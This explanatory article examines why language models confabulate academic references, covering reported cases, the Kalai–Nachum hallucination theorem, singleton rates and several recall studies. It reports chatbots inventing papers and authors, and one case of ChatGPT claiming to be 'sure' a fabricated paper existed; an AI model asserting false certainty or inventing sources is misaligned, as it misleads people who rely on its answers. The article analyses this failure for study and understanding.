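# Why language models confidently misremember obscure papers, and why asking them to say when they are unsure often fails

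## How a chatbot credited physicists with papers they never wrote

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Students and researchers often ask chatbots that run on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, for academic references. Many of the references they get are false. The title sounds plausible, the authors are real people in the right field, and the journal exists, but no such paper was published. This happens most with little-known work, and chatbots give false references in the same tone as true ones. Telling a model to say when it is unsure helps somewhat, but the model often gives a false reference anyway.

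In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich with a doctorate in physics, asked it about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon". She had made up the phenomenon to test whether the program could tell what exists from what doesn't. The name was convincing because electromagnons are real (they are magnetic waves in certain crystals that an electric field can set off), and physicists do call some magnetic structures cycloidal. According to NPR's *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you*, the answer was so specific, and its citations so plausible, that Kubacka checked whether the phenomenon might be real after all. When she looked at the citations more closely, she found that they credited well-known physicists with publications that did not exist.

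NPR's account gives neither the names nor the titles, but readers can check a false paper that ChatGPT credited to the palaeontologist Mike Taylor: "The future of scholarly publishing is in our hands", by M. P. Taylor and M. L. Knope, in *The Conversation*, 2021. Taylor (2023), in *More on the disturbing plausibility of ChatGPT*, could find no such article. He did not recall ever writing for that site, and he had never met anyone called Knope. But he does write about scholarly publishing, and he was alarmed that someone who knew his work fairly well could easily have believed the citation.

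Nothing in NPR's account suggests that Kubacka told ChatGPT to admit doubt. Steipe (2022), in *ChatGPT's Achilles Heel*, came close to doing so that same month, in a conversation about computer science. He asked for papers on how to trace a language model's statements back to evidence, and ChatGPT gave him three, two of which it had invented. He pointed this out and asked for two more "for which you are sure they exist". ChatGPT replied with two papers "for which I am sure they exist", but only one was real. When he asked who wrote the invented paper, it named four researchers and placed them at two American universities.

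That is one conversation with one early model. But *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist* (2023) describes the same sequence in economics: ChatGPT admitted that it had cited non-existent papers, promised real ones, and then cited more that did not exist. It also gave correct citations for Kahneman and Tversky's "Prospect Theory" and Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*, but nothing visible distinguished its correct references from the ones it made up.

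### What training leaves in the model

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text would have had a higher probability. The penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.02 for a probability of 0.98 and about 0.51 for a probability of 0.6. This training favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true.

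Once training ends, a language model can no longer consult the text it learned from. Recalling from memory here means answering from what training left in the model's weights, without a search or a document. Tay (2025) notes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the early free versions of ChatGPT did not search the web, so in 2022 it could only answer from memory.

A search of a library catalogue returns nothing when a paper has no entry, but a language model's weights contain no entries to search. A famous title appears thousands of times in the training text, with the same wording and beside the same names, so training makes the model likely to reproduce it exactly. For a paper that appears once or never, the model has little to draw on beyond the general patterns of its field, such as who publishes in it, how its titles sound, and which journals publish them. Those patterns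 are enough to produce a convincing reference.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that cleaner training text would not cure this, at least under conditions that pretraining tends to meet. Even if every statement in the text were true, a model fitted to it would still produce some falsehoods, because some facts follow no pattern that it could learn. Their example is birthdays. Much of a reference is equally arbitrary, since you can't tell from a paper's subject that it starts on page 475. They also reject the common explanation that chatbots go wrong because they are "just autocomplete". Humans also speak one word at a time, and the proof covers any model that fits the distribution of text, whatever order it writes in.

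The second stage, post-training, turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and adjust its weights to favour answers that people or other programs rate highly. At this stage a model can learn abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces some kinds of falsehood, but argue that it leaves models with a strong tendency to guess, because most of the tests developers use to judge them give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know".

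Post-training also shapes a model's tone, and in 2023 ChatGPT's tone was a poor guide to whether its references were real. Spennemann (2023), in *What has ChatGPT read?*, asked it for lists of 20 or 50 references on archaeology and cultural heritage. Replies would open by saying that a language model has no direct access to databases, then give the list anyway. One reply offered ten "reputable references" on Australian archaeology, of which eight did not exist and two had the wrong year. Only one of the 17 sets of references came with a warning that some entries might be fictional.

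### Writing a reference one token at a time

Most citation styles begin with the author. When a model is asked about magnetism in crystals, the names of physicists who work on magnetism become likely, and the model writes one of them. It then uses that name, along with the rest of the text, to compute the next probabilities, so the title that follows will tend to suit the author. The journal then suits the title, and the year falls somewhere in the author's career. The identifier comes last and is usually a DOI, a string of characters that points to one published work. In formats that put the title first, the authors have to suit the title instead. In either order, each part fits the parts before it, which makes the citation plausible but does nothing to ensure that a paper with those details exists.

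A toy example, with made-up numbers, shows why the finished title gives no warning. Suppose that a title has eight words and that the model picks each of them at probability 0.98, given the words before it. The probability of the whole title is the product:

P(title) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × … × P(word 8 | words 1 to 7) = 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

A hundred requests would yield this title about 85 times. If training left only a faint trace of the paper, and each word had a probability of 0.6, the probability of the whole title would be 0.6⁸, or about 0.02. A hundred requests would then yield this title about twice, and many other titles the rest of the time. But someone who asks once sees one eight-word title in either case, and both read equally well. Sampling yields some title unless the model gives enough probability to a different sort of answer, such as an admission that it can't recall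 the paper.

Removing the randomness doesn't help. If the program always takes the most probable word, it produces the same faintly remembered title every time, which makes the title look more reliable than it is. A high probability doesn't prove that a title is correct either, because the model would reproduce a false title with a probability of 0.98 per word if the training text repeated it often enough.

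Asking for a long list can push a model to produce references it doesn't remember well. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine openly downloadable models write 108,000 computer science references from memory, in lists of five, ten or fifteen. One of the models, an instruction-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, got 55% of titles right in lists of five and 34% in lists of fifteen. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and dropped sharply after that. Chen and colleagues think the models use up their best-remembered papers early. The models still produce as many references as the request calls for.

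Some evidence also suggests that models invent new references each time. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 passages from published biomedical papers that had each cited a non-existent work, removed that citation, and asked language models to supply one. The new titles bore little resemblance to the old ones, with an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. We would expect this if models compose references on the spot instead of repeating false ones they have picked up. It is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, though, because nobody knows which models wrote the original references.

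False recall is a wrong answer given from memory as if it were remembered correctly. Most researchers call it hallucination, including Kalai and colleagues, who note that it differs fundamentally from human hallucination. Others, such as Spennemann, call it confabulation, the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material. That term fits references better, but it still suggests a mind that believes what it reports.

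The toy probabilities also help explain calibration, a statistical term for the match between stated confidence and how often answers given at that confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. One can test a model's references the same way, by looking up all those it offers at 70% confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes a model's internal probabilities towards a loose form of calibration, but the person asking sees only a neatly formatted title, without those probabilities.

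### Fabricated and corrupted references

Taylor's article with the unknown Knope is a fabricated reference because the work does not exist, though one of its authors and its outlet are real. ChatGPT also gave him a corrupted reference, meaning one that gets the details of a real article wrong. It placed the article in *Wired* in 2020, but Brian Resnick and Julia Belluz had published it in *Vox* in 2019. Other writers make much the same distinction in different terms. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates fabricating references from corrupting their bibliographic data, and Tay calls a citation to a non-existent work a "ghost reference".

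Spennemann took apart several of the references that ChatGPT gave him, and two of them show the difference well.

| Part | Fabricated: "Post-Spanish Contact Archaeology of Guahan (Guam)" | Corrupted: "Reckoning with ruins" |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Best and Clark, both real | DeSilvey and Edensor, correct |
| Title | Suits the region; no such article | Correct |
| Year | 2008, plausible | 2012; should be 2013 |
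| Journal | Real, but it ceased in 2006 with volume 5 | Correct |
| Volume | 7, which never appeared | 36; should be 37 |
| Pages | Meaningless without the volume | Wrong; they seem to come from volume 27 |

The wrong volume in the right-hand column matches the wrong year, because volume 36 of that journal appeared in 2012. This is what one would expect of a program that fits each part of a reference to the parts already written.

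A reader can repair a corrupted reference by searching for its title, but searching for a fabricated one finds no paper. It can take a while to be sure that none exists, because the journal and the people named are real. *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (2023) reports that ChatGPT gave 450 references in answer to 160 questions, and that 385 of them (86%) did not exist. The journals were often real, and so were many of the named authors, some of whom were prominent medical scientists even though the questions were about agricultural technology.

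The line between the two kinds is less clear than the definitions suggest. ChatGPT correctly credited John Bintliff with *The Annales School and Archaeology*, a real book from 1991, but listed it as a nonexistent chapter in the proceedings of a conference on Roman archaeology. Spennemann classified this reference as confabulated. He did the same with "Reckoning with ruins", although its title, authors and journal are all correct.

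Choices like these can change the totals a good deal. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, checked 641 references from mid-2025 ChatGPT and Gemini models, all of which could search online. They counted 3% as fabrications and 64% as "metadata mismatches", meaning real papers with at least one wrong field. But they looked up the DOI first and compared the reference with the paper it led to, so an invented title with an unrelated paper's DOI would count as a mismatch. In 54 cases, the title, first author, year and journal all disagreed with the paper the DOI led to. Some of those may be real papers with a wrong DOI, but if all were inventions, the share of fabrications would be about 12%.

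Topaz and colleagues searched for the title instead. One model's reference to a study of fat tissue and heart disease matched the title of a real paper, even though its identifier belonged to an article on orthodontics.

A reference can also have every detail right and still be useless because the work does not support the claim, which Tay calls citation unfaithfulness. When Steipe asked ChatGPT for two papers that were sure to exist, only one was real. That reference had this fault as well as the wrong year, because ChatGPT said the paper used methods for tracing evidence that it does not use.

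### What has changed since 2022

Kubacka and Steipe tested a chatbot that was a few weeks old. Newer models recall far more, and Topaz and colleagues provide the best measure of how much more. They gave 69 biomedical passages, each with one reference missing, to 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026. None of the models could search the web. The prompt asked for the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and an identifier.

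Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated and 14.9% were correct in every field the researchers checked. About 28% were corrupted, meaning they cited real papers but had a missing or wrong identifier or some other mistake. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined. These averages mix large models with very small ones, and old with new. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references and got 31.8% fully correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, getting every field right in 54.6% of its responses. At the other end, Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated 98.4%.

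As recall improves, models still credit scientists with papers they never wrote, but the mistakes are harder to spot because the paper is real and only some of the names are wrong. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal and the year were right more than 95% of the time, but the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the co-authors were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers in 76.6% of its responses, almost as often as Opus 4.6 at 77.6%. But Sonnet 4.5 named the authors correctly in only 28.7% of those responses, compared with 78.7% for Opus 4.6.

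The test was lenient because Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the paper suited the passage. A model could pass by citing any real paper it remembered well, provided the details were right. A model asked about a particular obscure paper cannot substitute one it knows better. But the test was also harsh, because a prompt that demands a complete reference encourages guessing. Topaz and colleagues also warn that newer models may do better partly because their training text runs to a later date.

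Only two of the 26 models declined with any frequency. Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information, which gave it the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%. But 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Sonnet 4.5, an older model from the same company, hardly ever declined and fabricated 13.0% of its references.

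## Three chatbots, three wrong titles for one dissertation

On May 9, 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI and the lead author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and none of them searched the web. Each gave a different wrong title.

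| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |
| GPT-4o | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek R1 | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT | 2007 |

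GPT-4o came closest, naming the right university and missing the year by one. DeepSeek and Llama got everything wrong. But all three titles were plausible for a machine learning researcher, so the models had learned the patterns of the field.

Three answers to one question can only illustrate the problem. The question also didn't invite the chatbots to admit doubt, but the paper's opening prompt, which asked for Kalai's birthday, did, and the answers were still wrong. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly different test, in which one chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. Based on the toy probabilities in the previous section, we would expect a faint memory to produce answers that change from one attempt to the next.

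### Writing a true statement and recognizing one

Deciding whether a statement about Kalai's dissertation is valid looks easier than writing one. Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with this task, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem, and prove that a calibrated model that does badly at it must also write falsehoods.

We divide the plausible statements a model might write into valid ones (V) and errors (E), and assume, as before, that the training text contains only valid statements. In the Is-It-Valid test, half the statements come from the same distribution as the training text and half are random errors. We can apply this test to any language model, because a language model assigns a probability to every statement. We count the model as classifying a statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

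For any base model, meaning a model that has been through pretraining but not post-training, the following bound holds:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that it gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. For dissertation titles this is tiny, because each thesis has one right title and a vast number of wrong ones.
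- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements that it rates above 1/|E| and how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 appears in both ways a model can fail the test. First, it can rate an error above the threshold. The model then generates that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice the error's 1/(2|E|) probability of appearing in the test. Second, it can rate valid statements below the threshold. If such statements make up 30% of the training distribution, they make up 15% of the test. A calibrated model must also put about 30% of its probability on low-rated statements. Very little of that can go to valid ones, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. So nearly all of the 30% goes to errors, about twice the 15% of the test that the model gets wrong this way.

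A made-up example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, only one of them right, and the model gives each a probability of 0.001. That is slightly below the threshold of 1/999, so the model rates every answer as an error and gets half of the test wrong. No probability exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/999, or about 0.999. The model's actual error rate is 99.9%.

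The bound is weak for a badly calibrated model, but pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave its high-rated statements too much probability overall, scaling them all down would reduce its training penalty, and training would push the weights in that direction. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit the training text very badly.

*Paper close reading*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that this result is trivial, since anyone can turn a language model into a classifier by setting a threshold on its probabilities. The post covers only the paper's abstract and introduction, but it guesses the construction correctly. The objection has some force, because err_iiv comes from the model's own probabilities, so the bound by itself only connects two faults of the same model. To predict anything, we need to show in advance that the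 classification will go badly for some kind of fact.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and colleagues find such a case in what they call arbitrary facts. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has seen enough text can spell words correctly in new sentences, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. OpenAI's announcement compares learning birthdays to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's date of birth, which no program could do, however well it told cats from dogs.

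In the formal version, each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question. Knowing a million other dissertation titles would then not help a model guess Kalai's. Training can't depend on answers that are missing from the training data, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were picked after training finished. On such questions, a model does no better on average at the Is-It-Valid test than a coin toss. Doubling an error rate of one half gives one, so a calibrated model that answers these questions will nearly always be wrong.

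Real titles are not quite this arbitrary. Anyone who knows Kalai's field could guess that "machine learning" appears in the title, and GPT-4o got the university right. But a reference needs the exact wording, which is harder to guess.

The next step is to estimate how often questions concern facts that are missing from the training data. Nobody can count them directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. Good–Turing estimation puts the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species at about 20/100, or 20%. If she has seen many species just once, there are probably many more she hasn't seen yet.

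Kalai and colleagues apply this to training data. A singleton is a question answered exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the total number of training examples. Singletons matter because they indicate how many questions have answers the model never saw. The theorem doesn't imply that models fail on the singletons themselves. The proof includes a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen, even those it saw only once, and makes mistakes only on questions whose answers it never saw.

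That model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose 30% of the training answers to every question about dissertations are "I don't know". On a question it has never seen answered, the calibrated model declines 30% of the time and guesses the other 70%. It has learned how often people decline, which doesn't depend on whether the model has the answer.

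### What a singleton rate of 20% implies

Imagine training data made up entirely of questions about dissertation titles, with 20% of the examples giving a title that appears only once. For a base model asked such questions, the theorem guarantees with a probability of at least 99% that

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, 0.20, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. If every question has at least 1,000 plausible wrong titles, the second term is at most 0.002. The third term accounts for randomness in which facts end up in the training data, and it depends heavily on N.

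| Training examples (N) | Third term | Lowest possible error rate if δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | No guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 8.0% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 18.3% |

So a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% errors only approximately, and only for very large collections and well-calibrated models. With 100 million examples and a δ of 0.05, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to 13.3%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models have error rates barely above the singleton rate, so if a real model gets 60% of these questions wrong, singletons can't be the whole reason.

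The 20% also has to be a share of all training examples, not of distinct titles. Suppose 20,000 titles appear once and another 80,000 appear ten times each. A fifth of the titles are singletons, but there are 820,000 examples, so the singleton rate is only 2.4%. The error rate is an average over questions that come up as often as they do in the training data, so someone who asks only about obscure theses should expect a much higher rate.

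### Do singletons explain false references?

Most wrong titles like these are probably not statistically inevitable. Kalai and Vempala (2023) wrote in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that there is "no inherent statistical necessity" for models to hallucinate the titles of references, although they were working with an earlier version of the theorem that covered neither prompts nor "I don't know" answers. Even papers that nobody cites tend to appear on their authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models might have too little capacity, since the weights that store article titles also have to store everything else.

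The 2025 paper still used a dissertation title as one of its main examples. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), opens instead with the question "What does PGGB stand for?", which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek all answered wrongly. It also states that references should have a low singleton rate, yet have been a prominent source of hallucinations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a minimum, but it means the best-known part of the argument is a weak explanation for the kind of error in this dissertation test.

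Both versions give another explanation, which they call poor models. The first bound applies whatever makes the Is-It-Valid test hard, and sometimes that is the model itself. A model that uses only the previous two words can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind". Given equal numbers of such sentences about men and women, it will get at least half of them wrong however much text it trains on. The *Nature* version suggests that references may be another example, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

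*Paper close reading* doubts that purely random facts are the reason models hallucinate, and asks how the paper handles model capacity. The paper's section on poor models, which comes after the part the post covers, shows that limited capacity would produce errors, but doesn't measure how many false references it causes in any real model. The *Nature* version cites follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the predicted link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. These experiments support the theorem where its assumptions hold, but don't show how much it explains about false references.

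The post also points to a cause that the pretraining bound doesn't cover, the limited knowledge of the people and programs that rate answers during post-training. A rater who has never heard of Kalai's thesis may well prefer "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" to "I don't know", and post-training would then reward the invented title. The three chatbots in the dissertation test had all been through post-training, so we can't tell from their answers which stage caused the errors.

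### Is false recall inevitable?

Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 paper goes further and says it is inevitable only for base models. Its counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program could be useless for most purposes, but it would never hallucinate, which is enough to refute the claim that every language model must produce falsehoods.

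According to the bound, this program must be badly calibrated. Calibration here means matching the distribution of text, so poor calibration isn't necessarily a fault. If people usually answer questions about dissertations with a title, a model that declines whenever it has no title to give doesn't match what people write. This is why the *Nature* version says models that have been through successful post-training "should be poorly calibrated".

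Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination. They use the term innovation for the probability that a model produces statements outside its training data. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that the training data give no hint about which unseen statements are true. Under these assumptions, they prove that a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone won't stop it.

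The second assumption is reasonable for dissertation titles but much too strong for arithmetic, where a model can work out sums it has never seen. Their framework also defines a fact as anything the source of the training text could have produced, so a true statement from anywhere else counts as a hallucination. Within those limits, the result fits the database example, because a program that only repeats stored answers or declines doesn't innovate.

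A model that never said anything new would be much less useful for most purposes. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) find in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or miss part of the range of valid ones. References are different, because someone asking for a dissertation's title wants the actual title. A model could stick to the titles it has learned, look up the rest or decline to answer, and the user would lose very little.

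The model has to tell which titles it has learned, which is difficult. OpenAI's announcement argues that this can be easier than knowing the answers, since a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so. But a model that knows some Māori has to judge how likely its answer to each question is to be right, and large models are in that position with academic papers. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 often declined, but it still fabricated some of the references it gave.

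## How well models recall papers that few people cite

In early 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies how to spot fabricated papers, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. He didn't recognise the reference. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* that its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. But the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

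The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Brett Duane, one of its authors, said they had also used ChatGPT to look for references and had checked its suggestions. He called this one "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" and said it had been included by accident during drafting. The journal corrected it in March. The citation's title was close enough to the real one for Cabanac to identify the preprint, so a model can remember part of a paper and make up the rest. Several experiments have tried to measure how much a model remembers of well-known and little-known work.

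### Recall and citation counts

Outsiders can't count how often a paper appears in a commercial model's training text. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) used citation counts as a stand-in, since a paper that many others cite will appear in many reference lists and web pages. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without search access, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and looked up all 100 references on Google Scholar. Niimi's longer paper, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), analyses the same 100 references, so it adds detail but is not a replication.

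Fifteen of the references were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. The prompt had told GPT-4.1 to leave a field blank if it was unsure. One of the made-up references, "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", is printed without a volume or page numbers. The model may have left those fields blank, but it still made up a title and credited it to four authors.

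To score the references to real papers, Niimi used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. He then computed the cosine similarity between the list for GPT-4.1's reference (a) and the list for the correct one (b):

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical references score 1. The scale is lenient, because a reference with the right title but invented co-authors and the wrong journal, volume and pages still scored 0.80. Across 81 references, the best-fitting line was

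similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

The predicted score is 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000, so each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2. Citations account for 56% of the variation in the scores.

Another test, by Niimi, provides weaker evidence than its scores suggest. Niimi split all 100 references at the median of 818 citations and scored each 2 if it was correct, 1 if partly wrong and 0 if invented. The high-citation group averaged 1.245 and the low-citation group 0.725. But an invented paper has no citations, so the 17 inventions presumably went into the low group, where they would lower the average even if citations had no effect on recall. Without them, the low group would average about 1.09, and most of the gap would disappear.

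### Is there a threshold?

Niimi argues that GPT-4.1 starts to shift from composing references to recalling them when a paper has around 90 citations, and reports that it reproduces them almost word for word above 1,248 citations. Both thresholds are less certain than these figures suggest.

The figure of 90 is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the similarity scores, rescaled so that the worst reference in the sample scores 0 and the best scores 1. Any such curve has a midpoint, and this midpoint would move if the worst reference had scored differently.

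The figure of 1,248 citations comes from a single paper, a 2021 study of deep learning for tables of data. It was the least-cited paper in this sample whose reference GPT-4.1 got almost exactly right. The fitted line gives a similarity of only 0.76 at that count. GPT-4.1 gave perfect references for some more famous papers, including one with twelve authors and 75,567 citations, but it got plenty of others above 1,248 citations wrong. For example, it gave the wrong year, journal, volume and pages for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which has 12,218 citations.

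GPT-4.1 also chose which papers to name, and most were famous. As in the test by Topaz and colleagues, this probably makes recall of obscure papers look better than it is.

### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon (2025) varied the topic instead. In June 2025, he had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders, with at least 20 references per review. The disorders were major depression, which researchers have studied heavily; binge eating disorder, which they have studied less; and body dysmorphic disorder, the least familiar of the three. For each disorder, one prompt asked for a general overview and the other for the evidence on digital treatments.

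| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, digital treatments | Fully correct, both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |

GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on depression, the most familiar of the three topics, compared with 28% on binge eating and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Its real references on body dysmorphic disorder contained many more mistakes than those on binge eating.

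The effect of a narrower request is less clear. Overall, GPT-4o fabricated 24% of references in the specialised reviews and 17% in the general ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The specialised review had a clearly higher fabrication rate for binge eating but a lower one for body dysmorphic disorder. Each rate in the table comes from a single review, written in one conversation, where each reference can influence those that follow. So 24 references from one review are weaker evidence than 24 separate requests.

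Asking for 20 references may have mattered as much as the topic. There are more than 100 clinical trials of digital treatments for depression but only about a dozen for binge eating. GPT-4o could have cited other kinds of work on binge eating, but it had much less to choose from. Chen and colleagues found that models became less accurate as they worked through a list, and with a fixed quota this decline would start sooner on a small topic. GPT-4o gave only 17 references on digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder, which may have limited how many it made up.

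### Which details go wrong first

A model can get a paper's title right and its page numbers wrong. Among the 68 partly wrong references in Niimi's sample, titles and first authors were steadily more accurate for papers with more citations. Co-authors and journals were nearly always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi suggests this is because people mention a paper's title and first author in all sorts of text, while the other details appear mostly in reference lists.

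Whether GPT-4.1 got a paper's year right had almost nothing to do with how often the paper was cited (the correlation was 0.04). Niimi thinks the model guesses a year from the period when a topic was most active. A simpler possible explanation is his prompt, which asked for recent papers and showed a sample entry dated 2023. He prints four faulty references next to the correct versions, and GPT-4.1 dated all four to 2023, although the papers came out between 2020 and 2022.

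Linardon also found that numbers were wrong more often than names. Among the references to real works, about 15% had a wrong author list, 16% a wrong title and 15% a wrong journal. The year was wrong in 23%, the volume and pages in 30% each, and the DOI in 38%. A working DOI doesn't prove that a reference is real. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of its 35 fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on other topics.

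Topaz and colleagues found nearly the reverse: years and journals were far more reliable than author lists. But they compared these details only in references whose identifier led to the right paper, and the model probably remembered those papers better than most. The models and prompts also differed between the studies. So details don't go wrong in a fixed order, and a reference with the correct title and first author can still have other errors.

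### What citation counts miss

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested recall on a much larger scale, with 1,400 factual questions. In 345 of them, Li named a computer science researcher and asked for the person's subfield and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors. The prompt told the model to say so if it didn't know the person. The table shows the average recognition rate across 140 models.

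| Researcher's total citations | Number of researchers | Average recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

Models are more likely to recognize researchers with more citations, but there is no threshold at which recognition suddenly jumps. The table counts citations to all of a researcher's work, so it can't be compared directly with Niimi's thresholds for single papers. Citations and the h-index, a related measure of a researcher's output, together explain only about 35% of the variation in recognition between researchers.

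Some of the rest seems to come from how often other people write about the work. A researcher called Psaras had only 318 citations, but 69% of models recognised the name, which Li attributes to a connection with IPFS, a widely used system for sharing files. Models recognised researchers with common East Asian names less often than those with distinctive names (23% against 45%, after allowing for citations). Li concludes that recognition depends on how many training documents state the particular fact next to the particular name. That is plausible and fits the singleton argument, which is also about how often a fact appears, but Li had no access to the training text and couldn't count those documents.

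Models' answers to questions about institutions and places support the same idea. For subjects with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73% of names right but only 47% of founding years. For the most obscure subjects, they got 30% of names and 26% of founding years right. A subject's fame helps a model learn its name much more than its founding date, because most texts that mention a famous bridge, for example, don't mention when it opened.

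*Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) flagged 9% of the questions in the first version of the paper as ambiguous or wrong. It flagged 25% of the questions about researchers, because at least two researchers shared the name. Li accepted the criticism and dropped 89 questions from the scores in the revised version, but the table above still covers all 345 researchers. Some of the models' failures to recognise people with common names are therefore due to faults in the test.

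### How far recall has improved

Over three years, Li and a few friends asked new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, several models could name challenges from multiple years. GPT-4o's answer resembles a reference with a real author and an invented title, because the model had learned enough to identify the subject but not enough to supply the details.

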